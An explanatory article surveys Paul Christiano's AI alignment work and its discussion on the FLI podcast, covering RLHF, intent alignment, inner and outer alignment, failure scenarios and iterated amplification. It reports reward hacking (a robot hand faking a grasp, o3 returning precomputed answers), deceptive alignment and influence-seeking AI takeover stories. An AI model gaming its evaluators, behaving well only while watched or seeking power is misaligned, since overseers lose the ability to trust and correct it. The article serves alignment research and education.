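# Paul Christiano's views on AI alignment and their discussion on Lucas Perry's FLI podcast

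## The podcast, Paul Christiano and what is on record

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind modern chatbots, and has written for more than a decade about how to keep far more capable systems safe. Lucas Perry hosted the AI Alignment Podcast, an interview series from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. On the show, researchers discussed proposals that Christiano had started or shaped. Christiano does not seem to have been a guest himself, since FLI's lists contain no interview of him by Perry. He has explained his views in essays and in conversations with other hosts.

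The Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast site lists episodes from the first, in April 2018, to September 2020. FLI's *Our content* archive covers January 2019 to the last episode, and a page of Perry's work at FLI covers October 2018 to January 2020. Christiano does not appear as a guest in any of these, or in a listing of the whole podcast feed. The lists have gaps. For instance, the podcast site omits the episodes with Geoffrey Irving and Evan Hubinger, which are both in the archive. FLI could also have recorded an interview that it never published or later withdrew, but a published interview from 2019, for example, would have to be missing from all four lists.

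### Perry's series

The first episode, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, was an interview with a Berkeley doctoral student who worked on how machines can infer what people want. Perry promised conversations with "technical and non-technical researchers" on the social, political, ethical and technical sides of building beneficial AI, and left open what a "value aligned" system would be. Later guests included the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill on moral realism and moral uncertainty, Stuart Russell on the control problem, Jeffrey Ding on China's AI ambitions, and Paul Scharre on autonomous weapons. The last episode of the separate series, with Andrew Critch, came out on 16 September 2020. Perry continued to interview alignment researchers on the Future of Life Institute's general podcast.

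Christiano's ideas matter in about ten of these conversations, and several of the guests had worked with him. Irving (March 2019), who discussed debate between AI systems as a way of supervising them, had been a colleague at OpenAI. Jan Leike (December 2019) and Dario Amodei, who appeared in 2022 with Daniela Amodei to discuss their company Anthropic, co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) with Christiano. That paper brought human feedback to modern neural networks. Rohin Shah, the most frequent guest of the group, surveyed the field in December 2018, in two parts in April 2019, with Buck Shlegeris in April 2020, and again in 2021. Hubinger (July 2020) compared proposals for building safe advanced AI, some of them built on Christiano's, and Critch (September 2020) asked what research human survival requires beyond alignment. These conversations are second-hand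 evidence of Christiano's views, because the guests were interpreting his proposals and most had research programmes of their own.

### Christiano's career and his own interviews

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and then took a doctorate at Berkeley in what he calls statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how much a program can infer from a limited number of examples. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from 2021, he said he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. In April 2021 he announced a new nonprofit for that work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), in *Announcing the alignment research center*. ARC also ran a project that tested other developers' models for dangerous abilities, which became the independent evaluator METR. By April 2024 he was head of AI safety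 at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job there was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that bear on national security. He has since returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* describes the centre's programme as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, and then using them to detect and correct misalignment. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the company's board as well, but according to the Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on that board. As a government adviser he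 recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano's two longest early interviews were with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in 2018 and 2019. In 2019 he also talked to AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, about reasons for optimism. AXRP, a podcast on research into existential risk from AI, interviewed him in 2021, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did so in 2023 and 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen in the second interview. It came out on 16 November 2026, a few days after Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. These were three public talks on successive evenings about alignment, control of self-improving AI, and governance. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* has recordings of all three.

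His position at OpenAI matters for anyone weighing what he has said since September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published on the day of his appointment, Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. When readers questioned him about it, he said he owns no OpenAI equity.

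### Training by reward

Nearly everything Christiano has proposed starts from how developers train AI systems, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a simulated robot. Its policy, a neural network with many adjustable numbers, turns the observation into an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward. At first the actions are more or less random. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely, and it repeats this over what may be thousands of hours of experience. Training is meant to increase the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. No one explains the task to the network, so training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

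Someone therefore has to write down the rule that produces the reward. In a video game, the rule can simply use the score. It is hard to see what formula over a robot's sensor readings would work for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from the 2017 paper. Even a backflip is awkward to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip reward that took two hours to write. The formula multiplied the speed of a simulated robot's backward roll by a factor that grew with its height, its backward slide and the effort in its joints. The robot did flip, though not very gracefully.

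A slightly wrong formula can cause worse problems than ugly flips. Hadfield-Menell explained why to Perry in the first episode of the series, using Goodhart's law: once people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. An objective that a designer can program directly will probably only correlate with what the designer wants, and hard optimisation can break that correlation. The result is usually called reward hacking, where a system scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Christiano raised this concern in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he wrote that developers currently train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

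### Learning the reward from people

One way to avoid the formula is to show the machine what to do. It can copy a demonstration, or infer from it what the demonstrator wanted (the "inverse reinforcement learning" of Perry's first episode). But this requires a person who can perform the task, and no one can demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and is shaped nothing like a human's. Another way is for a person to watch the agent and score each action, but they would have to watch for as many hours as the agent practises. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that takes little of people's time and only requires them to recognise good behaviour. Others had already trained agents from human ratings and rankings, mostly on much simpler tasks. The new contribution was to make this work with deep neural networks without taking too much of people's time.

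The method has three steps.

1. **Compare outputs.** The agent acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second neural network learns to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour in such a way that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
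3. **Train against it.** An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent, with the second network's output in place of a hand-written reward.

The steps run at the same time. As the agent improves, it produces new behaviour, people compare clips of that behaviour, and their comparisons update the reward model.

The second step rests on a simple piece of statistics, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write R(A) for the reward that the model predicts for clip A, added up over the clip, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

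P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Equal totals give a 50% chance that the person chooses A. A one-point lead for A raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to give the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so the penalty is small when the model gave 73% to the clip the person chose and much larger when it gave that clip 27%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is a random click, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%. They trained several reward models at once so that they could send people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This way of choosing pairs was crude and made the results worse on some tasks.

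They tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to grade it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to come close to ordinary training with the true reward. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent learned a good deal on most of the seven Atari games tested but often fell short of ordinary training. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score gave an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from.

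Unlike the other tests, the backflip came with no reward to hide from the agent. The agent learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI described the result as more elegant than the flip produced by the hand-written formula. Overall, the researchers estimated that their method reduced human effort by roughly a factor of a thousand. For an Atari game, they estimated that labour would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25, so there was little left to gain from asking people fewer questions.

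The paper also contains an early case of a learned reward going wrong. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true objective, and the agent optimised that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The comparisons in this experiment came from a program with access to the real score, so human error was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training, as the agent moves into behaviour that the reward model has not yet been trained on.

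Continuing feedback helps only if the people giving it can tell good behaviour from bad. In the game Qbert, human comparisons did not get the agent past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. OpenAI's post describes a more worrying case, in which researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while people judged it from a camera view. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges approved, the reward model learned from their approval, and training reinforced the trick. All three steps worked as designed, because the method optimises for people's approval rather than for success at the task.

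The researchers saw what the hand was doing, so they were able to fix this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges gauge depth. Christiano later led the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, where people compare written answers instead of video clips. The same weakness is harder to fix there. A reader can tell which of two short replies is more polite, but may be unable to tell which of two long programs hides a flaw, or which of two investment plans will turn out better in ten years. Christiano proposed giving human judges AI assistants for such work, an idea he developed into iterated amplification.

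## The alignment problem and the case for prosaic alignment

Christiano wants systems that actually try to hold the object, unlike the robot hand, which won its judges' approval without holding anything. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers now usually call this intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of “alignment”.

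An aligned AI in this sense can still get things wrong. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to do what the user wants. Knowing more about the user would make it a better assistant, though not a more aligned one. It should also weigh how much the choice matters against how annoying it would be to ask first, and it may misjudge that too. An aligned AI could also make grave mistakes, such as accidentally building an unaligned AI.

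A very capable AI may also not be trying to help people. In a 2021 AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano used the field's stock example of an AI that wants lots of paperclips to exist in the long run. Humans want to flourish, so the future becomes some compromise between the two goals. If the AI is far more competent than people, the compromise may be nearly all paperclips. Teaching this AI more about human wishes would not help, because it isn't trying to fulfill them.

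The definition leaves out a lot, including the question of which goals are right. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), he called his conception of the problem slightly narrow and said it excludes most of what people normally worry about. He excludes those problems because he thinks they are less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. He also admits the definition is very imprecise. No one knows exactly what it means for a neural network to try to do something, and knowing its training objective does not answer the question. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

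Shah at first defined the problem more widely, as how to get AI systems to do what we want, including working out what that is, in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)* (2019). By the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), he had shifted his emphasis to failures in which an AI competently does something its designers did not intend. These include a calendar assistant that starts sending unwanted emails for its user, but not an AI that helps a terrorist bomb a city, because that AI does what its designer intended.

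Shah also separated intent alignment from impact alignment, which concerns what the system actually does. If an AI pressed a button that it sincerely believed would bring happiness, but the button launched nuclear weapons, its intent would be fine despite the catastrophic impact. Shah told Perry that impact is clearly what people care about in the end, but he preferred to work on intent because researchers can study whether a system is trying to help separately from whether it is able to. That seems a reasonable way to divide the work, though even a complete solution to intent alignment would guarantee less than the word "aligned" suggests.

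### Why start with known methods

In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on what he called prosaic AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can. The prosaic kind would come from existing machine-learning techniques and more computing power, without new insight into how intelligence works. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

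1. Developers might build AGI with known methods. He put the chance above 10%, since learning algorithms with lots of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that require understanding how to think.
2. If they did, no one would know how to align it, and the process of building it would not necessarily teach them.
3. Researchers can start now, because the problem is nearly as tractable today as it would be with the finished system in front of them.
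4. The work would be useful even if AGI turns out to need new ideas, because it will probably still use many of the same techniques and inherit their problems.
5. Therefore prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

Christiano argued that alignment research can be useful before anyone knows how AGI will be designed. He said that existing alignment proposals hardly depended on the details, and that there was a limit to how much knowing the design would help. If four designs are equally likely and each needs a completely different alignment method, a researcher who picks one has a one-in-four chance of being right, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most four times as efficient. In general, the gain is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work matters about ten times more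 if AGI arrives within 15 years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. AGI that arrives early is also more likely to come from known methods.

To show what could go wrong, Christiano imagined companies run entirely by reinforcement-learning agents that maximise profit. Such a company might sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also influence government policy and extort people. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward signal, and the law could restrain the company while it was weak. Both safeguards would fail once the agents were much more powerful than their owners and the police.

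Known methods did turn out to be enough for very advanced AI. Today's most capable systems are neural networks that developers train on a far larger scale than in 2016, using gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's numbers to improve its score. Christiano expected a slightly different route, with reinforcement learning most likely to produce superhuman systems. Language models instead learn to predict huge amounts of human text first and go through reinforcement learning afterwards. This probably helps, because the model already has a good idea of what people mean by a request before reinforcement learning begins, but understanding what people want doesn't guarantee that the model will try to do it.

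Hubinger, who had worked with Christiano at OpenAI, defended the prosaic approach to Perry as a research strategy in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). He thought there might well be surprises on the way to AGI, but that since no one can say in advance what they will be, the best guess is that advanced systems will look something like current ones.

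### Competitiveness

According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano has endorsed, his goal is AI assistants that only try to help their operators and are also competitive with unaligned alternatives. Competitive assistants would cost little more to build and run, and would perform almost as well.

Christiano's reason was that if safe systems cost much more, everyone might agree to use only weakened AI that people can control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage. The more powerful the AI, the bigger that advantage would be, and even a few defectors might rapidly overtake those who kept to the agreement. Christiano compared the situation to nuclear weapons and thought the world would probably cope, but with a significant risk of disaster, especially if AI progress were fast or international politics tense. If safety adds 5% to the cost of a system,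 for example, ordinary regulation may be enough to make developers pay for it. If it makes the system ten times as expensive, they will have a strong reason to cheat, and governments will need an agreement that holds worldwide.

### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger explained to Perry that training can fail in two ways. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that would be good for a system to pursue. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model that pursues that objective. Perry remarked that the podcast had until then mostly covered outer alignment, without making this explicit.

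Hubinger's example of an inner failure is a model that learns to solve small mazes, where a green arrow marks the exit. The designers reward it for reaching the exit, which is what they want, so the objective is fine. They put it in larger mazes where the arrow is no longer at the exit. The model may get lost or find the exit. It may also navigate expertly to the arrow, because heading for either one earned the same reward in every training maze. Hubinger considers this last outcome the dangerous one, since the model keeps its ability in the new mazes but uses it for the wrong goal.

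Shah told Perry about a real experiment in which something similar happened. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped skilfully over obstacles and enemies, ran to the right-hand end and stayed there. Shah did not think this was great evidence that networks pick up arbitrary goals, because a machine-learning researcher told about the setup would probably have predicted the result.

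The problem gets much worse if a model understands that it is in training. Whatever its goal, the model does best by behaving well while people can still change it or switch it off. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. Tests may not reveal it because the model has an incentive to pass them, so Hubinger thinks researchers will also need ways to inspect a network and see which algorithm it is running.

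### Two stories of failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described what might happen if no one solves intent alignment. He thought the popular image of a malicious AI suddenly overpowering everyone was probably wrong, unless AI progress is very fast, and offered two other scenarios.

One scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper," is slow and mainly about outer alignment. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but has no such test for whether Alice would help create the society that Bob wants. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to achieve, so the gap between the two kinds of goal grows. Companies raise profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, while police forces make people feel safe by suppressing complaints and hiding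 their own failures. For a while people notice the problems and fix the measures. Eventually this becomes too complicated for humans, and the AI systems that take it over are themselves pursuing something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

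AI systems already game measurements in software tests. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had done this, which is called reward hacking, on automatically scored research and programming tasks. When asked in one task to write faster code, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned that instead. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. The model had access to the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

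Unlike the assistant that bought apples by mistake, o3 could tell what the user wanted and did something else, so this was a failure of intent alignment. To decide whether the fault is outer or inner, Shah would ask what the training rewarded. If similar tricks earned o3 high scores in training, the fault is outer, because the objective was wrong. METR's result is weak evidence about whether models will seek power over the long term, which is the subject of Christiano's other story.

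That story is sudden and mainly about inner alignment. Training tries an enormous number of policies and keeps the ones that score well. Once the policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because good performance is how a system gains influence. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is much more specific. But training changes a policy gradually, so a roughly correct goal might take hold before the system is capable enough to perform well just to gain influence. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it.

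Once AI systems seek influence, that behavior would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to the systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. The systems are useful at first, with occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. If people handle the small failures well, there may be no medium-sized failures to warn them of a larger one. In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a bang," a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster then sets off a chain of failures too large to recover from, and the systems no longer have an incentive to behave well.

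The two stories do not match outer and inner alignment perfectly. Christiano wrote that there is no clean line between a measure that breaks down and a system that was never pursuing that measure. Shah also finds the distinction unclear when people supply the feedback, because it is often ambiguous how they would have judged a situation they never saw.

Christiano's account to Filan two years later was closer to the slow story. He compared misaligned AI to bad employees, except that there would be ten of them for every human and they would do nearly all the important mental work. People could not easily take that work back, because they would have no comparably efficient alternative and the systems would be powerful enough to stop them. In his default picture, humans are like a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens and cannot work out whom to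 hold accountable. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he similarly thought the most likely danger was a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. His account still allows for violence. A reader of the 2019 essay had complained that its wording made people forget about robot armies, and Christiano told Filan that, without great care, AI would be running most of the militaries that matter.

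### Three objections

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He doubts that known training methods will produce the goals developers intend. Hubinger told Perry that he agreed with many people at MIRI that inner alignment is the main obstacle, but he was more hopeful about solving it. Evolution is an example of the problem. It selected humans for spreading their DNA, but humans ended up caring about simpler things, such as avoiding pain. A baby who cared only about its DNA would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of having children. Hubinger warned against taking the analogy too far, since gradient descent is a different process. MIRI's alternative was to look for a theory of intelligence first. Shah explained that its researchers wanted guarantees almost as strong as proofs,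 because experiments on weak systems cannot give enough confidence about vastly more intelligent ones.

Christiano had answered this objection in 2016. He argued that to show no one can align prosaic AGI, a critic would have to rule out every possible approach, and the existing arguments were nowhere near that rigorous. He added that if the task is impossible, it is very important to find out, because humanity would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe, and AI researchers would probably want strong evidence before they changed course. This is a good reason to do the research, but it gives little reason to expect it to succeed in time.

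In a written debate with Christiano in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued that researchers get poor feedback on alignment work, because ideas such as "intelligence" are too big to break into testable parts. He also argued that methods that work in the laboratory may fail once an AI starts to store what it knows in a new way. For example, tools that read a network's internal numbers would miss notes that the AI had left for itself on the internet. Christiano thought the feedback was much better than that. He thought researchers could almost certainly produce reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy works, and could probably do the same for deceptive alignment if it became a problem. METR's tests of o3 support his view that reward hacking can be measured, although measuring it is easier than finding a remedy that will still work on much stronger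 systems.

Alfour also doubted that AI could supervise AI. Christiano had described a planning model whose proposals people score with the help of a supervising model, and Alfour asked how the supervisor would keep up as the planner learned new techniques. In Christiano's design, the planner and supervisor are parts of the same network and see the same data, so the supervisor can draw on what the planner has learned. Alfour then argued that even a well-aligned model might become part of a larger system of models and tools that no one had aligned. Christiano replied that people should give a lower score to any plan that would lead to such a system. If they approve the plan anyway, their evaluation has failed. If the model ignores their evaluation, it was already misaligned. But he broadly agreed that methods such as RLHF and interpretability would not help with the risk Alfour described.

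According to the Future of Life Institute's notes on the 2020 episode, Critch thinks existential risk is most likely to come from the side effects of competition between many AI systems and the people and organisations behind them. Even if every system does what its user wants, their interactions could be deadly, much as factories that each serve their customers can together poison a river. Critch expects companies to work out how to align one system with one user because customers will pay for it, but no one has a similar incentive to make all the systems safe together. Progress on the one-user problem could add to the danger by making AI more useful and speeding up its spread.

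Christiano accepts that such dangers exist but treats them as separate problems. When a reader of *What failure looks like* listed several, including AI propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane, he replied that most were not about intent alignment as such, though aligned AI might help to solve them. He also told Filan that he was scared of how people's values might change once machines do much of the thinking. His disagreement with Critch is therefore largely about whether the market will take care of intent alignment. METR's results are some evidence that it will not do so automatically, since customers have every reason to want a programming assistant that does not cheat. Customers can also notice cheating and complain about it, whereas a deceptively aligned model would give them nothing to complain about until it was too powerful to stop.

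## Iterated amplification, step by step

RLHF works as long as people can recognise a good answer. Christiano designed iterated amplification for tasks where they can't. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do either job, or take in enough information to judge how well an AI is doing it. Another example in the paper is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate people's judgments of such designs, but those judgments may be poor. Waiting to see how the systems turn out would give better data but take about ten years.

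In Christiano's method, people make judgments with the help of copies of the model they are training. For the transit question, a person might ask one copy to compare the costs, another to compare how useful the designs are, and a third to look for risks. The person then weighs the answers, which involves value judgments such as how much risk to accept. The model learns from the result, hopefully picking up the person's values along with the skill.

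### The loop

Write H for the person, X for the model, and Amplify(X) for H working with several copies of X. Training goes like this:

1. Start with an X that answers at random.
2. Give H a question. H thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help, and a copy of X answers it. H does this several times and can choose each subquestion in light of the earlier answers.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
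4. Train X to give that answer when it sees only the original question. This step is distillation.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved X.

At first X's subanswers are useless, so H can only answer questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns those answers too. Amplify(X) stays slightly more capable than X, which keeps training to match it. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's part of the work and produces the data that X learns from.

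The loop closely resembles the training of AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess. AlphaZero searches ahead with its current network, then trains the network to reproduce the results of the search. The rules of Go determine who won, but in amplification only H's way of splitting questions and combining the results defines a good answer.

Shah explained the method to Perry in 2019, in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. Suppose the process starts with an aligned agent of ability 5, which could be a person. Distilling it into a fast model loses a little ability, leaving the model at 4. A person working with many copies of that model might reach 8, but slowly. Distilling this team gives a fast model of ability 7, and the cycle repeats. Perry asked why the model would stay aligned through each distillation, and Shah called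 that an open problem. The hope is that the team is always smarter than the model it is training, so it can reward the model in a way that is hard to game.

### Humans consulting HCH

If the loop went on forever and every step worked perfectly, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

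One problem is that the definition does not always determine a single answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy does any work, and any answer would fit the definition. A reader suggested a worse possibility, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that if a bad solution exists, someone would have to rule it out. Other readers suggested that each copy should answer what it can and pass on only smaller questions, which would at least end the chain.

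In a finite version, suppose each person splits their question into three, and the splitting goes four levels deep. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. At ten minutes each, they take about 20 hours in total, though no one works for longer than ten minutes. Now suppose that each answer has a 99% chance of being right, that mistakes are independent, and that the final answer is right only if all 121 are. The chance that the final answer is right is then 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%. A fifth level would add 243 questions, which would triple the total time to about 61 hours and reduce the chance to below 3%.

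Error correction makes the tree much more reliable. If three people answer each question separately and the majority wins, a wrong answer gets through about 3 times in 10,000 instead of once in 100. The 121-question tree then comes out right about 96% of the time, for three times the work. But this requires the three people to make different mistakes, and three copies of one model may well make the same one. Real trees could tolerate more errors than this calculation assumes, because some subanswers hardly matter and the person combining them may notice that one looks wrong.

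### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the loop on five puzzles whose answers a computer can work out. In one, X was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to find an item's position after a given number of shuffles. The question of where an item is after 20 shuffles can be split into where it is after 10 and where an item in that position would be after 10 more. Another puzzle was to find the distance between two points in a network. In all these experiments, a hand-written program rather than a human split the questions and combined the answers.

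For comparison, the researchers trained a model in the ordinary way, on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks too, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computing per question. But it called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, but they thought amplification would probably keep its advantage, since splitting a question is easier than answering it without help.

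These tasks were ideal for the method because every question split neatly into parts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn to do it when the splits are messy. They had also started with a set of training questions that already covered all the subquestions, and a designer would normally have to construct such a set. The experiments did show that training can stay stable when a model learns from a team that includes copies of itself, which was not obvious beforehand.

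### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit that Christiano helped to fund, studied whether people can split problems into parts in this way. The idea that they can do so even for very hard problems is called factored cognition. In Ought's early experiments, participants split a task into parts, did each part separately and combined the results. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that participants began to split up the work of checking answers instead in March 2019, because any interesting task required an enormous tree of work and it is often easier to check an answer than to produce one.

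In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and the other trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and for each question a new judge had to decide which expert's reply to trust, using the same process. These trees grew too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer.

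Ought (2020) then ran a more limited test on 49 film reviews. One expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If any step looked too weak, the claim counted as false. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method was right 69% of the time, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones.

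The 69% looks fairly promising, but Ought chose the cut-offs behind it after seeing the data, and two other choices gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought also could not tell whether two levels of argument worked better than one level, which scored 65%. This was the most important open question, because factored cognition depends on deeper trees solving harder problems.

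Some of the errors suggest why splitting is hard. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations contained the words "kids" and "brats" for the activists, but the evidence that they were older was scattered across the review. No short quotation could therefore correct the impression, although anyone who read the whole page would have understood.

### Debate and recursive reward modelling

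Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as another way to supervise models that know more than their judge. In the example Shah gave Perry, one model answers a question with 12 and the other with 15. They argue, and a person decides which gave more true and useful information. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1. The method relies on lies being easier to point out than to get away with, at least when the opponent is equally capable and has the same information.

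Shah thought debate and amplification were more alike than they look, since both rely on a tree of considerations too large for any person to work through. In amplification, a person looks at one question and the answers directly below it. In debate, the judge follows a single path that the debaters choose, from the top of the tree to the bottom. This could save the judge a lot of reading, but only if the debaters are good enough to find the weak points in each other's arguments.

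Leike's recursive reward modelling is closer to RLHF. Shah's example was an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole book for every piece of feedback would take a lot of time, so people first train assistant models to summarise the plot, comment on the prose and describe how the characters develop, then use them to evaluate the novel. If the assistants' work is also hard to judge, people can train more assistants to help judge it.

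Recursive reward modelling differs from the 2018 version of amplification mainly in that the person and their assistants produce a score for the model to maximise, whereas in the 2018 version X learned to imitate the answers of H and its helpers. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important uses of amplification would need scores too. In those cases the two methods would be much more alike, and would share the risk that the model learns to game its evaluators.

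Hubinger compared several such methods in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He defined imitative amplification as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* episode, he told Perry that he was probably most optimistic about this proposal, provided it came with an extra safeguard. He thought the goal was reasonable because a tree of people might well do the right thing and humans have solved many coordination problems. He found debate more questionable because people might fall for a very persuasive argument that no counterargument could undo.

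The safeguard deals with inner alignment. While the model learns to imitate, a person assisted by the model also looks inside it for signs of deception, and training penalises any they find. Hubinger preferred to check whether the model cares about anything beyond the current training episode, because a model that doesn't has no reason to behave well now in order to get its way later. This seems sensible, but it relies on tools for reading a network's internal workings, and Shah had told Perry a year earlier that none of the existing tools seemed especially good.

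Hubinger was unsure whether amplification would be competitive. The training is similar to ordinary language modelling, which was already working very well with GPT-3. The finished system's usefulness would depend on whether people can break all the questions that matter into smaller ones.

### Objections and replies

Shah described a task that is hard to split up. People who know no differential geometry are asked to solve the last problem in a textbook on it, and each person gets ten minutes. No one has time to read the book, and it isn't clear that any number of ten-minute contributions would make up for that.

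In reply to the general worry about splitting questions, Christiano and colleagues argued that splitting does not need to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from them. Copies can also work one after another. Human organisations outperform individuals at many things even though office politics slows them down, and copies of a model don't have that problem. The trained model also doesn't have to split questions the way H did, and may learn to treat a problem as a whole.

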